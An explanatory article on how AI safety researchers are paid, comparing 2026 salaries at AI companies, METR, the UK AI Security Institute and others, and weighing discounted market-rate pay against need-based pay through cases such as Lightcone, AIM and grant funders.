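# How much to pay AI safety researchers: market rates, need-based pay, and what each does to talent and output

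## Who employs AI safety researchers and what they are paid

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is scientific and technical work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour nobody intended. Most people who can do it have other options, because testing a large language model for dangerous behaviour takes much the same skills as building one, and technology companies pay a great deal for those skills. Every employer and funder of safety research therefore has to decide how closely to match the companies' salaries, and people in the field have disagreed about this for years.

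Much of the work is experimental. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* covers topics that include supervising systems that outperform their human supervisors, keeping systems harmless under hostile conditions, and creating badly behaved models to study how the behaviour arises. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) also covers interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. Other researchers work on mathematical and philosophical questions and run no experiments.

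### Who pays

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, employ safety researchers alongside the people who build their products. Some of these jobs, such as OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, are open to applicants with no experience in safety. The people OpenAI hires for that job will work closely with the teams that train its models.

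Safety nonprofits are charities and research groups outside the AI companies that work mainly on AI safety. METR, in Berkeley, California, is one of the best known. It measures what AI systems can do on their own and publishes assessments of the risk that people lose control of them. METR had about 30 staff when *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compared it with public regulators.

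Two government bodies matter most for pay comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models, some of them before release, and describes itself as the largest and best-funded team in the world working on the risks of advanced AI. Its researchers could do the same work at a company or a nonprofit. For example, its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* posting is for a team that studies, among other things, models that recognise when someone is testing them. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It had 125 staff in late 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy analysts, and only some of its six units deal with safety.

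Universities employ AI safety researchers as professors, postdoctoral researchers and PhD students. Universities once led AI research. Less than a decade ago, a university laboratory could afford the few chips needed to train a language model, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts, but companies now build the leading systems. How much safety research universities still do depends on what counts as safety research. The forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued that people in the field overlook much of the academic work. One commenter replied that about 70% of all safety work, weighted by its value, came from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the field's money and staff.

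Some researchers have no employer and live on grants from philanthropic funders, so the funder has to set their pay. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both fund work in the field, including university research such as the paper *Regulating AI Agents*. Newcomers often enter the field through training fellowships such as MATS, which pairs them with an experienced researcher and pays them a stipend for a few months.

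Chen, in *Sixteen schemes for AI safety*, calls hiring good people the top problem for most safety organisations and expects new funding to make talent even scarcer relative to money.

An employer can set pay in three main ways. Market-rate pay equals the best offer the person could get from another employer, usually a large technology or AI company. Discounted market pay is a fixed share of that offer, for example 70%. Need-based pay covers what the person needs for a modest, sustainable life, whatever their outside offers, seniority or performance. For illustration, if each researcher could earn $400,000 at a company and live modestly on $100,000, a salary budget of $2.8 million would pay for 7 researchers at the market rate, 10 at a 30% discount and 28 on need-based pay. The same people might not apply in each case.

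### What the jobs pay in 2026

Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical roles at the main employers. They found ranges of $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU AI Office, $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute, $200,000 to $340,000 at METR, and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies, where some salaries exceed $724,000. Policy and legal staff in these company offices also earn more than their counterparts at the EU AI Office. They earn roughly $199,000 to $290,000, while the EU AI Office pays its policy and legal staff on the same scale as its technical staff.

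The public bodies' salaries come mostly from official pay scales. The companies' salaries come from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, and are mainly for jobs in London, Dublin and Munich. All of them leave out equity, which is pay in shares or options whose value depends on how well the company does. The European salaries are also an imperfect comparison for METR, which is in the San Francisco Bay Area and competes most directly with the companies' Californian offices.

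METR has since raised its pay. In March 2026 it advertised a general opening for researchers, *Member of Technical Staff*, at $285,548 to $503,116. In August it advertised *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* at the same range, rounded. *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a post that involves managing other researchers, had a base range of $250,000 to $450,000, with "much higher" pay possible for exceptional people. METR says on its *Careers* page that its policy is to offer base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

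The UK's AI Security Institute pays more than ordinary government salaries by adding a "technical allowance" to base pay. Its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* posting, which closed in September 2026, lists a base salary of £47,355 at level 4, where the institute expected to hire for its model transparency team. The allowance brings the total to between £85,000 and £95,000, but the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base. Three months earlier, the level 4 base was £44,195 and the total was the same. A smaller allowance therefore offset the increase in base pay, and employees gained only about £900 a year in employer pension contributions.

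Academic pay is lower still, especially for PhD students. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised posts for research associates at around £45,500 to £51,500 and for senior research associates at up to £58,482. These posts were not specific to AI safety, but they give an idea of what a researcher with a doctorate can expect to earn outside industry.

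Within the companies, pay varies with grade, team and city. Google DeepMind asks for three years' experience for its research engineer post, while its *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* post is much more senior. OpenAI is also hiring for *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), and Anthropic's alignment team is hiring for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026).

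| Employer | Role | Date | Salary per year, without equity | In addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agent safety researcher, San Francisco | 2026 | $380,000–$500,000 | Equity |
| OpenAI | Misalignment researcher, San Francisco | April 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | Equity; bonus for some staff |
| Anthropic | Alignment researcher or engineer, San Francisco | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | Equity |
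| Anthropic | Alignment researcher or engineer, London | February 2026 | £250,000–£270,000 | Equity |
| Google DeepMind | Senior staff safety scientist, US | June 2026 | $262,000–$365,000 | 25% target bonus; equity |
| Google DeepMind | Safety research engineer, US | August 2026 | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% target bonus; equity |
| METR | Technical staff, Berkeley | March 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 | No equity |
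| METR | Technical staff, research, Berkeley | March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 | No equity |
| AI Security Institute | Research scientist, all levels, London | September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | Pension |
| Gardhouse and colleagues on the EU AI Office | Senior technical staff, Brussels | 2026 | $52,000–$109,000 | No equity |
| The Alan Turing Institute | Research associate to senior research associate, London | August 2026 | £45,505–£58,482 | No equity |

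On salary alone, METR now pays about as much as Anthropic and OpenAI, and more than Google DeepMind pays a research engineer. The bottom of METR's general range is above the top of that Google DeepMind range, but slightly below it once Google DeepMind's 15% bonus is included. The comparison is rough because the jobs are at different levels, but it shows that the "market rate" varies by company.

Equity makes the market rate even harder to determine. None of the three companies states the value of its equity in its job advertisements, and Google warns applicants that its grants are discretionary and not guaranteed. A nonprofit such as METR has no shares to give. Suppose an AI company and METR each offer a researcher a $500,000 salary. METR is paying the full market rate if the company's equity is worth nothing, but only half of it if the equity is worth another $500,000 a year. An employer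 with a policy of paying "70% of market" therefore has to decide how to value equity before it can set salaries.

The pay gap between public and private employers is clearer, at least in London, where both hire. A level 4 researcher at the AI Security Institute earns roughly a third of the salary Anthropic offers there, excluding equity, and a research associate at the Turing Institute earns about a fifth.

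### How the gap grew

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its 2016 tax filing is an early record of what a charity had to pay for the best-known people in AI. According to Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, it paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million that year, and Ian Goodfellow more than $800,000 for only part of the year. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million* reported that salaries and benefits took over $7 million of the $11 million OpenAI spent in its first year. OpenAI may still have been paying below the market, because a nonprofit could not offer stock options. The New York Times made that point at the time, and the LessWrong post *A.I. Researchers Are Making More Than $1 Million* reproduces the passage.

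Those salaries went to a few stars, but METR's job advertisements give a longer record of pay for ordinary research staff. METR's *ML Research Engineer/Scientist*, which dates from around the start of 2024 (it refers to Anthropic's first safety policy, of September 2023, as recent), offered $158,000 to $276,000. A research scientist at METR could earn up to $365,000 in the same period. By late 2025, METR's *Research Stream Lead* offered $250,000 to $450,000, and the general range followed in March 2026. Some of the rise at the top may be because METR had by then merged several research jobs, including senior ones, into one opening. Merging jobs cannot explain the rise of about 80% at the bottom of the range.

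Anthropic's salaries rose too. An earlier version of its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* posting, published some time after the release of Claude 4 in May 2025, offered $315,000 to $340,000. By March 2026 the posting offered $350,000 to $500,000 for the same job. The top of the range rose by $160,000 in less than a year, which is more than anyone on the EU AI Office's senior technical scale earns in total. So METR has kept up with the companies on salary, by nearly doubling its lowest offers in about two years. The large gaps that remain come from the companies' equity and from lower pay in the public sector.

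### The dispute

In the early 2020s, an Effective Altruism Forum user called dy objected that funders were paying people in the most expensive places in the world and basing salaries on what those people could earn at Google, "minus a discount".

The objection rested on dy's view that money can solve engineering problems such as the moon landing, but that an institute given a billion dollars to prove that P does not equal NP, a famous open question in computer science, would probably fail. Big advances in mathematics, dy argued, tend to come by luck, from people who happen to have been thinking about something else. dy also argued that much of the important progress in universities comes from PhD students and postdocs, who work for far less than Google pays, mostly for the prestige of discovery and the careers that may follow.

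The first commenter, who wrote *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, agreed but admitted to having no solid argument, only a "yucky feeling" at the idea that the best use of money is to lure someone away from one very large salary with another. dy then argued that an employer who hires X people at salary Y could instead hire 2X people at Y/2. In dy's view, whether the best candidates accept depends less on the salary than on how much they expect the surroundings to help their work and, "more cynically", on how prestigious the institution looks. Having twice as many colleagues may also improve the surroundings, which could make the larger, lower-paid group more attractive to join.

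dy concluded that basing salaries on need would lead to better research, especially if funders let people work from cheaper places such as India, the former Soviet countries or Europe. Some of those who now move to the Bay Area for these jobs would have preferred to stay where they were. dy did allow for one complication, which is that people get angry when an employer cuts a salary they have come to expect, so lowering existing pay is a different proposition from setting it low at the start.

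A person's reservation wage is the lowest pay at which they would take a given job, and dy in effect claims that good colleagues and prestige bring it far below Google's salary, even for the best researchers. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of suitable candidates rises when pay rises by 1%. If dy is right, this elasticity is low among the people who matter most. The sum with 2X and Y/2 includes only salaries. The full cost per researcher also includes everything else that one more person uses, such as computing, office space, management and mentoring, and halving the salary does not halve those. Nobody in the exchange discussed mission commitment, which is how much a person cares about the goal of the work apart from the pay, although a low salary might well affect how committed the applicants are.

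Another participant also disliked high salaries but disagreed with the conclusion. This person asked whether the others agreed that salaries "roughly track skill level" and argued that, if they do, getting the most competent people onto the problem matters much more than looking frugal. Someone answered, "Roughly speaking, I think so", and the discussion ended there.

This argument addresses the weak point in dy's. If Google pays some people twice as much because they are much better at work that safety research also needs, an employer offering half as much may hire twice as many people and get less research. If Google is paying partly for skill at building products, or for living in an expensive city, the loss from paying less is smaller. Both sides could be right, because salaries could track skill quite well and the most skilled people could still be willing to work for much less than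 they are worth to Google, given the right colleagues. Need-based pay would then be a bargain, but how common this is depends on how researchers choose jobs.

In the exchange, dy treated Google's salary as the amount needed to draw someone away from other work. In 2026, however, the better-paid alternative to a job at METR or the AI Security Institute is often a safety job at OpenAI or Anthropic. A researcher who turns down the lower offer may therefore still do safety research, but for a company that also builds the systems being studied.

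## Pay tied to the market rate

An employer that pays the market rate, or a fixed share of it, has to work out what each person could earn elsewhere. Lightcone Infrastructure has explained in unusual detail how it does this. It runs LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Lightcone supports AI safety work rather than doing research itself, but it hires programmers who could work at Google or Meta, so it faces much the same problem as a research nonprofit.

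### From a market figure to a salary

The employer first chooses a comparison job. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021), Oliver Habryka, Lightcone's chief executive, announced that it would pay industry salaries minus 30%. Readers interpreted this differently. One, who sometimes did contract work for Lightcone, thought 70% of the average local programmer's wage would be too low, because Lightcone would want better programmers than that, but that 70% of the highest offer a person could get would be quite reasonable. Habryka confirmed that he meant roughly the highest offer.

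By late 2024 Lightcone was describing the rule as 70% of a conservative estimate of what the person would earn in a similar industry job. The new wording can reduce pay by a larger percentage than the 30% discount does. For a programmer whose best offer is $450,000 but whose conservative estimate is $300,000, the 2021 rule gives $315,000 and the later one gives $210,000, which is 53% below the best offer.

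The employer then needs evidence of what the candidate's market rate is. In 2021 Habryka had not chosen a method, but expected to either ask a third party for an estimate or negotiate with the candidate. By 2024 Lightcone used a previous salary, a concrete offer from another employer, or an estimate from independent evaluators with industry experience. The average Lightcone salary was then about $190,000 and the median about $160,000, which implies market rates of roughly $270,000 and $230,000. The chief technology officer, who had made more than $400,000 before joining, earned about $300,000.

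The employer also has to decide whether to count equity. Suppose a company offers $350,000 in salary and $250,000 a year in shares. A 30% discount gives $245,000 if applied to the salary alone and $420,000 if applied to the whole package. Shares in a listed company have a market price, but someone has to guess what shares in a private company are worth. METR (2026) avoids the guess by describing its pay as competitive with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity". OpenAI advertises $295,000 to $500,000 plus shares for an alignment researcher, and a comparison on METR's terms would leave out the shares.

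Finally the employer applies the discount and any upper or lower limit. If M is the market figure, d the discount, C the cap and F the floor, then

pay = the larger of F and [the smaller of C and (1 − d) × M].

Lightcone has used both kinds of limit, in separate announcements. *Hiring*, an earlier advertisement for someone to run Lighthaven, offered industry pay minus 30%, with a floor of $120,000. The floor raises the offer for anyone whose market rate is below about $171,000. Someone who would make $100,000 elsewhere would earn 20% more at Lightcone.

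### What a cap does to the discount

In the 2021 announcement, Habryka was open to paying $315,000 to someone who would make $450,000 in industry, and gave no maximum. Habryka acknowledged in the comments that Lightcone could not have matched extreme earnings, such as the $10 billion Habryka estimated Sam Bankman-Fried made by founding the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Around the start of 2026, Lightcone advertised several jobs and restated the 70% rule, this time with a cap of around $300,000 to $400,000. It said it could not pay 70% of the packages above $5 million that some people in AI were getting.

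A cap of $300,000 takes effect once the market figure passes about $429,000, and a cap of $400,000 once it passes about $571,000. Above these thresholds, the real discount is 1 − C/M, where C is the cap and M is the market figure, so it grows as the market figure rises.

| Market figure | 70% of it | Pay with a $300,000 cap | Real discount | Pay with a $400,000 cap | Real discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
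| $250,000 | $175,000 | $175,000 | 30% | $175,000 | 30% |
| $450,000 | $315,000 | $300,000 | 33% | $315,000 | 30% |
| $600,000 | $420,000 | $300,000 | 50% | $400,000 | 33% |
| $1 million | $700,000 | $300,000 | 70% | $400,000 | 60% |
| $5 million | $3.5 million | $300,000 | 94% | $400,000 | 92% |

Someone with a $5 million package would give up $1.5 million a year under a plain 30% discount and at least $4.6 million under the capped rule. At the lower cap, even the $450,000 engineer from the 2021 announcement would now get $15,000 less than Habryka was open to paying then.

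Few of Lightcone's staff have likely had offers that large. A research nonprofit that copied the rule would reach the cap much more often, because alignment researchers at OpenAI can earn $500,000 before equity. For researchers who could earn that much, "70% of market" would mean a flat salary of $300,000 to $400,000. The only advantage is that the nonprofit wouldn't have to estimate their market value precisely, since any figure above the threshold leads to the same pay.

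### Whether a discount is fair

Commenting on the 2021 announcement, a forum user called AI_WAIFU asked why Lightcone wanted a discount when effective altruism seemed to have plenty of money. Someone replied with the example of a landscaper who charges $100 an hour and whose neighbour wants to hire them to plant a hedge between their properties. If the landscaper wants the hedge too, $100 an hour is arguably too much, because they get the hedge as well as the fee. On this view, someone who works for Lightcone because they care about the future also benefits from the work itself, on top of their salary.

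The analogy didn't include a fair price, but we can work one out using invented numbers. Suppose the planting takes ten hours, which would normally cost $1,000, and the hedge is worth $1,200 to you and $800 to the neighbour. At a fee of $700, you would each gain $500. You would get a $1,200 hedge for $700, and the neighbour would get $700 and an $800 hedge for $1,000 of work. That fee is 30% below the usual rate. If the neighbour cared less about the hedge, the fair discount would be smaller, so the argument supports some discount, but it doesn't establish a particular size or justify the same discount for everybody.

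Another reader objected that if the hedge benefits many more people than the two neighbours, it is unfair for the one who plants it to bear much of the cost. The reader proposed that everyone who wants the hedge help pay a landscaper the market rate, and the landscaper can then donate or not. If 100 households, including the landscaper's, benefited equally, each would owe $10 of the $1,000, so the landscaper's fair discount would be 1%. AI safety research, if it works, benefits almost everyone, so a researcher's own share of the benefit is tiny.

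This is a good reply as far as self-interest goes. But most people who would benefit from safety research pay nothing toward it, and the donors who fund much of the work at nonprofits also bear far more than their share. If a donor and a researcher both care about other people's safety, it is not obviously unfair for them to split the cost, with the donor giving money and the researcher giving up some salary. Taking full pay and donating part of it also differs slightly from accepting a lower salary, at least in the United States, because the researcher would owe payroll tax on the donated part.

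AI_WAIFU worried instead that this reasoning leads an employer to pay people less the more they share its values, which gives them a reason not to share those values, or to lie about it. A flat 30% cut partly avoids the problem, because a candidate who pretends not to care gets the same offer. An employer who followed the hedge argument strictly would cut pay more for people who cared more, and so would create that incentive.

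AI_WAIFU also pointed out that future pay depends on current pay, so a researcher who accepts a discount may keep earning less long after leaving the job. Someone else noted that a person who earns $450,000 at a company and donates 10% gives up $45,000 a year, yet may get as much credit as a Lightcone employee who gives up $135,000.

One commenter argued that rich organisations should not systematically underpay people, and cited an estimate that effective altruism had about $5 million for each active member. Most nonprofits pay badly because they are poor, this person said, and there is no virtue in it. Someone replied that funding constraints are "almost always fake". GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, could double its staff's pay tomorrow if it handed out less. If that is right, a rich employer still has a reason to pay below the market rate, unless it has nothing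 better to spend the savings on.

That may have been nearly true in 2021, but it was no longer true of Lightcone by late 2024, when the organization expected to spend $1.9 million more in the coming year than it earned. Paying its six core staff their full market rates, instead of an average of $190,000, would have added roughly $490,000 to the gap.

An engineer in a related 2021 discussion disagreed that a technology company's offer sets the fair price. The engineer had repeatedly turned down Google and Facebook for jobs that paid about half as much, and did not feel underpaid, because those jobs were better in other ways. On this view, a salary is fair if both sides freely prefer the deal to their alternatives, so a Google offer matters only as one of the candidate's options, and there is no reason to tie pay to it by a formula. The engineer thought Lightcone was, if anything, overpaying,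 since most small startups offer much less than 70% of what the big companies pay.

### Where the rule breaks down

Some candidates have no industry offer on which to base a salary. They may be philosophers or mathematicians whose skills have no obvious market rate, or people who have spent their whole careers in nonprofits. An outside evaluator can estimate a market rate, but if the salary is set at 70% of that rate, a $50,000 error changes it by $35,000 a year, and the candidate has little evidence to dispute the estimate.

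The employer could ask such people to get other offers. In the 2021 discussion, a software engineer warned that some would look at their options and change their minds. Others might not apply at all if they had to interview at several companies they didn't want to join just to avoid losing money. Habryka was happy for people to change their minds, and had told past employees to look seriously at other jobs even after making them an offer, so that both sides could be confident in the choice. That is a sensible way to avoid regrets, but a safety researcher who looks today may get an offer several times Lightcone's cap.

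The rule also gives strange results when a researcher's best offer is for work they think is wrong. Suppose two equally good researchers could each earn $800,000 training more capable models at an AI company, or $300,000 writing ordinary business software. The first would take the AI job, but the second thinks it is dangerous and would refuse. If the employer counts only offers a person would accept, a 70% rule with a $400,000 cap gives the first researcher $400,000 and the second $210,000, so the second loses $190,000 a year because they refuse that work. If the employer counts every offer, both get $400,000, but a safety nonprofit is then basing its salaries on the pay for work that some of its staff want to slow down. Setting pay by comparison with similar jobs, as Lightcone later did, helps only where similar jobs exist outside the AI companies.

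Unequal pay for the same work is harder to avoid, because pay depends on what each person could earn in industry. Lightcone's core staff move between programming, construction, fundraising and events, and almost all of them have managed each other at some point. If one could earn $400,000 in industry and another $200,000, the first gets $280,000 and the second $140,000, even while the second is managing the first. Lightcone advertised a salary of $100,000 to $300,000 for a post helping to run Lighthaven.

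A company can avoid this problem by ignoring the market figure. Oxide (2021), a computer company outside the AI safety field, paid all 23 of its employees the same salary and described this as a matter of honesty, integrity and decency. But when salaries are equal, employees who could earn more elsewhere take a larger discount from their market pay. A $250,000 salary is full market pay for someone who could earn $250,000 elsewhere and half of market pay for someone who could earn $500,000.

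### What other safety nonprofits do

Lightcone is unusual in publishing a percentage. METR aims to match the top AI companies on base salary but in effect offers nothing in place of their equity. It applies much the same standard to engineers who support the research, and has advertised a cloud infrastructure post at $285,548 to $428,581. It sets no fixed cap on pay for exceptional researchers.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, also offers "competitive salaries", but warns applicants for its research lead post that anyone who needs equity in a fast-growing startup may be better off at a company. Other groups publish a range and place people within it. The Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)* lists $150,000 to $400,000 for most people, depending on experience, and Transluce's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* lists $250,000 to $500,000. Timaeus, which applies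 singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to AI safety, bases its contractors' rates on salaries of $80,000 to $160,000, adjusted for experience and location, plus a premium of about 30%.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, promises salary and equity "benchmarked by role and experience" (*Careers at Apollo*). Two people with the same role and experience should therefore get similar pay, whatever other employers have offered them. Apollo can offer equity because it is no longer a nonprofit. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving the charity that had housed it to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). Its salaries are lower than METR's, perhaps because the equity makes up some of the difference. One San Francisco post was listed at $204,000 to $385,000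 (Effective Altruism, *Opportunities Board*).

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users, has gone furthest in matching the companies. In October 2021, days after Lightcone's announcement, it was still unsure what its pay policy should be, but it wanted salaries high enough to attract people from outside effective altruism, where almost all the talent was. In 2026 it is offering researchers $350,000 to $850,000 and an IT administrator $250,000 to $300,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research*. The job board Jobera lists an Anthropic post that calls for familiarity with safety research at $320,000 to $850,000, the same maximum as Redwood's. A researcher with a $1 million package elsewhere would take a 15% cut at the top of Redwood's range and a 60% to 70% cut under Lightcone's rule.

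## Pay based on need

Lightcone, METR and Redwood base salaries on what other employers pay. An employer with need-based pay instead bases them on the researcher's expenses, such as rent, childcare, debts and medical costs, plus enough saving for the arrangement to last.

Need-based pay is often low, but it can be high. Someone who supports three children in San Francisco on one income may well need more than Lightcone's median salary of $160,000. It also differs from equal pay, which Oxide used. If two researchers in London each earn £60,000, one who shares a flat can save, while one who supports a partner and two children may go into debt. A cost-of-living adjustment wouldn't help, because it corrects for London's prices but not for how much each researcher has to buy.

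Some charities have paid this way for years. In December 2018, Animal Charity Evaluators surveyed animal and effective altruism charities about pay. Of the 20 that answered, five named employees' needs as a main influence on pay, and six used need to set their current director's salary. Only two considered it when deciding what to offer a new hire. One charity paid some junior staff more than senior staff because the junior staff had student debt.

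### How a need-based salary works

The best-documented case is from outside AI safety: AIM, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, many of which work on poverty or factory farming. AIM had long described its pay as need-based, but until 2026 nearly everyone earned about the same, between £42,000 and £55,000 for full-time work, with a median of about £49,000. In 2026 it surveyed its staff, reviewed ten other organisations' pay policies, tried a draft policy on part of the team and sent it to lawyers. The board then approved a new policy.

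Each employee now fills in a budget, which AIM never sees, to work out what gross salary would leave them enough after tax. They then ask for a single figure and explain the main circumstances behind it. There is no negotiation, and managers don't question anyone's way of life. AIM agrees to the figure if it is consistent with the policy and the organisation can afford it. It reviews salaries every April, and sooner if someone's circumstances change.

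Full-time pay in London runs from £40,000 to £90,000, so the policy follows need only within that range. Someone who could live on £30,000 still gets £40,000, and someone who needs £110,000 gets at most £90,000. The ceiling is about what the UK's AI Security Institute pays a level 4 researcher.

Tax makes it expensive to cover employees' needs through salary. A British employee who earns more than about £50,000 keeps 58p of each extra pound, so covering a £12,000 nursery bill takes about £20,700 of extra salary, which is two-fifths of the gap between the pay floor and ceiling.

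Outside London, AIM adjusts the range by half the difference in living costs. In a city 40% cheaper than London, the range falls by 20%, to between £32,000 and £72,000, and the lowest salary buys a third more than it would in London. In a city 40% more expensive, the range rises by 20% and the lowest salary buys about 14% less. People in cheaper cities are therefore better off under this formula, which would not happen if pay were based strictly on need.

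### Why AIM changed, and what staff asked for

In the April 2026 survey, 47% of staff relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, and 88% were saving less for the long term than they wanted. And 35% said they were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their salary stayed the same. That last figure may be too high, because staff have a reason to sound discontented when their employer surveys them about pay. Still, 94% supported need-based pay, more than supported any alternative.

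AIM had also lost its preferred candidate at least three times in 18 months over roughly £5,000 a year. When everyone earns about the same, raising one salary by £5,000 can mean raising them all, which would cost £100,000 a year for a staff of 20. Need-based pay lets the employer raise only one salary, provided the candidate needs the money. If the candidates AIM lost simply had better offers, the new policy would in principle give no reason to match them. In practice, nobody checks the budgets, so a candidate could ask for the extra £5,000 anyway.

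Requests came in well below the ceiling and close to what the survey had predicted. The plan's obvious weakness is that all the staff could ask for the maximum, and nearly everyone outside the organisation who heard about it predicted that they would. The average salary rose by roughly £10,000, about a fifth of the old median. For 20 people, a rise of that size costs about £200,000 a year.

This is encouraging, but the people who asked had already accepted a job paying around £49,000. Many people with larger needs had never joined or had left, and AIM expects future hires to use more of the range. The executives had also shared their own requests as examples, which may have led other people to ask for less. This was only the first round, and someone who learns that a colleague in the same job earns £80,000 may ask for more next April.

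Some people may ask for too little. Before the change, staff tended to say they weren't comfortable asking for a salary that met their needs, and AIM found "a subtle culture of shame" about having such needs. Animal Charity Evaluators worried that some groups might systematically ask for less, so a policy meant to be fair would produce unequal pay for equal work. An employer who never sees employees' budgets can't tell whether someone needs little or is reluctant to ask for more. Publishing everyone's salary might reveal whether some groups are paid less, but it would also give colleagues a good idea of who has debts or a sick relative.

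It is also unclear what counts as a need. Some people see living in an expensive city as a need and others see it as a choice. If the employer counts a partner's income, a researcher with a rich partner earns less for the same work, but if it doesn't, it pays for things the partner could cover. AIM leaves such questions to the employee.

Letting people set their own pay doesn't guarantee that it will match their needs. The founders of charities that AIM helps to start have always set their own salaries, which they pay out of their seed grants, yet these salaries fell within a narrow range even though the founders' circumstances differed a great deal. AIM suspects that founders copied one another and AIM's own low salaries, and also that people with higher needs hadn't become founders. It now advises founders to work out what they need and pay themselves that, limited only by what their budget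 and donors allow.

### Grants for independent AI safety researchers

People who apply for a grant to do AI safety research usually have to name a figure too. One researcher, who applied in 2020 with a mortgage and daycare to pay for, used a spreadsheet to work out a need of $150,000 a year. That was a substantial cut from the researcher's industry salary, but most applicants seemed to be asking for a third to a fifth as much, and the researcher felt guilty about the request. People in the field who helped with the application all said it was fine, because funders could always refuse and probably cared more about the project's quality. The researcher made the request, and a funder agreed to pay.

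The researcher thought many of the other applicants were young, childless and willing to share a cramped apartment. For $150,000, a funder could have supported three to five of them. This is a serious problem for need-based pay, because a funder with a fixed budget has a reason to prefer people who need little. Parents are treated fairly only if the funder judges the project first and gives little weight to the cost. The people who reassured the researcher thought funders did roughly that, at least for grants of this size.

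The story appears in the comments on *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, a 2023 LessWrong post in which the user Akash reproduced part of a Facebook debate. In that debate, Thomas Larsen, who evaluated applications for the grantmaker EA Funds, proposed raising independent alignment researchers' pay to about $150,000 a year, depending on location, so that they could make better trade-offs between time and money. His figure matches the one in the spreadsheet, but he meant it as a general level of pay that would also apply to researchers without children.

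*Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* describes an approach that mixes need-based pay with discounted market pay. The fund, which was part of EA Funds, often started from 70% of what the applicant would earn for similar industry work where they planned to live. The fund manager compared this figure with the applicant's request and granted the request if the two were close. Otherwise, the manager could adjust the grant in either direction, but was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

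An applicant who could earn $200,000 in local industry would get $140,000, or 70% of that, if they asked for it. If they asked for $200,000, they would probably get less, and if they asked for $50,000, they might well get just $50,000. So 70% of the market rate worked more like a ceiling than a fixed rate, and below it people got roughly what they said they needed.

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants varied widely. In April 2023 it listed $6,000 for someone to spend six months on full-time study and alignment research and to start a research group in Buenos Aires, and $220,000 for another researcher's year-long stipend, about 18 times as much per year. Experience and local industry pay probably explain much of the gap, and need may explain only a little. A grantee also needs more money than an employee with the same household, because the fund provided no health insurance or office and grantees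 often spent part of the grant on running the project.

The fund closed in 2026. Its replacement, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, and its guidance to applicants has no 70% rule. Other funders now come closer to need-based pay. BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety and biosecurity, offers *Career Transition Grants* of $20,000 to $200,000 to people moving full-time into either field. It sets each amount according to the applicant's "plan and needs". The 84 grants so far average about $63,000, though they cover different lengths of time. Recipients who find a full-time job during the grant return the remaining money.

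Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* comes closer to a means test than anything else in the field. Applicants submit a rough budget of up to half a page, and the funder may reject promising people who already have equivalent support. Grantees must report any other income, and the funder may then change the grant. This saves money for people who need it more, but weakens the incentive to earn on the side. AIM asks for less information and relies on trust, which is probably easier with 20 colleagues than with hundreds of strangers.

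Funders have also changed which expenses they cover. BlueDot's rules for small project grants once typically excluded pay for the applicant's own time, as well as personal expenses such as childcare, even if these made the person more productive. Its *Rapid Grants*, which go up to $20,000, can now cover time and living costs.

### Paying people in cheaper places

Readers of the 2023 debate disagreed about whether $150,000 was a lot. One thought it was too little to compete for proven researchers even around Dallas and Fort Worth, where housing costs a third to a fifth as much as in the Bay Area. Another replied that it could pay for three top professors from Eastern European universities, who would work full time "and be happy about it". The second reader was considering research hubs outside the most expensive cities, much as dy had recommended in the earlier forum exchange.

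The first reader answered that an offer has to compete with other offers, not just cover the cost of living. If a professor in Romania can get a remote job at $200,000, then $50,000 is a bad offer, even if it would be enough to live well on in Bucharest. The advocate of Eastern Europe replied that people there usually can't find such jobs, because others can and will do the work for less. The first reader accepted that some professors might turn down better-paid work to stay near their families, keep their autonomy or serve the cause, but didn't want a funding strategy to depend on that.

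Both of them were really arguing about the market. If $50,000 is the best offer a professor can get, then $50,000 is market-rate pay, and the employer has found a cheaper market. That is a good reason to hire there, but only while the professor's other offers stay low. A few successful papers on AI safety could bring an offer from London or San Francisco, and an employer who pays based on need would have no basis for matching it.

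No salary data supported the claim about three professors. But another participant was confident that any top professor who asked for $50,000 a year to work on AI safety would get it immediately, and said that such people weren't applying. If so, the money was already available in 2023, and applicants were in short supply. The advocate of Eastern Europe partly agreed, since many good researchers in the region knew little about the field or what it paid. Another advantage of hiring professors is that they can run their own projects, whereas someone who needs a mentor costs much more than their salary.

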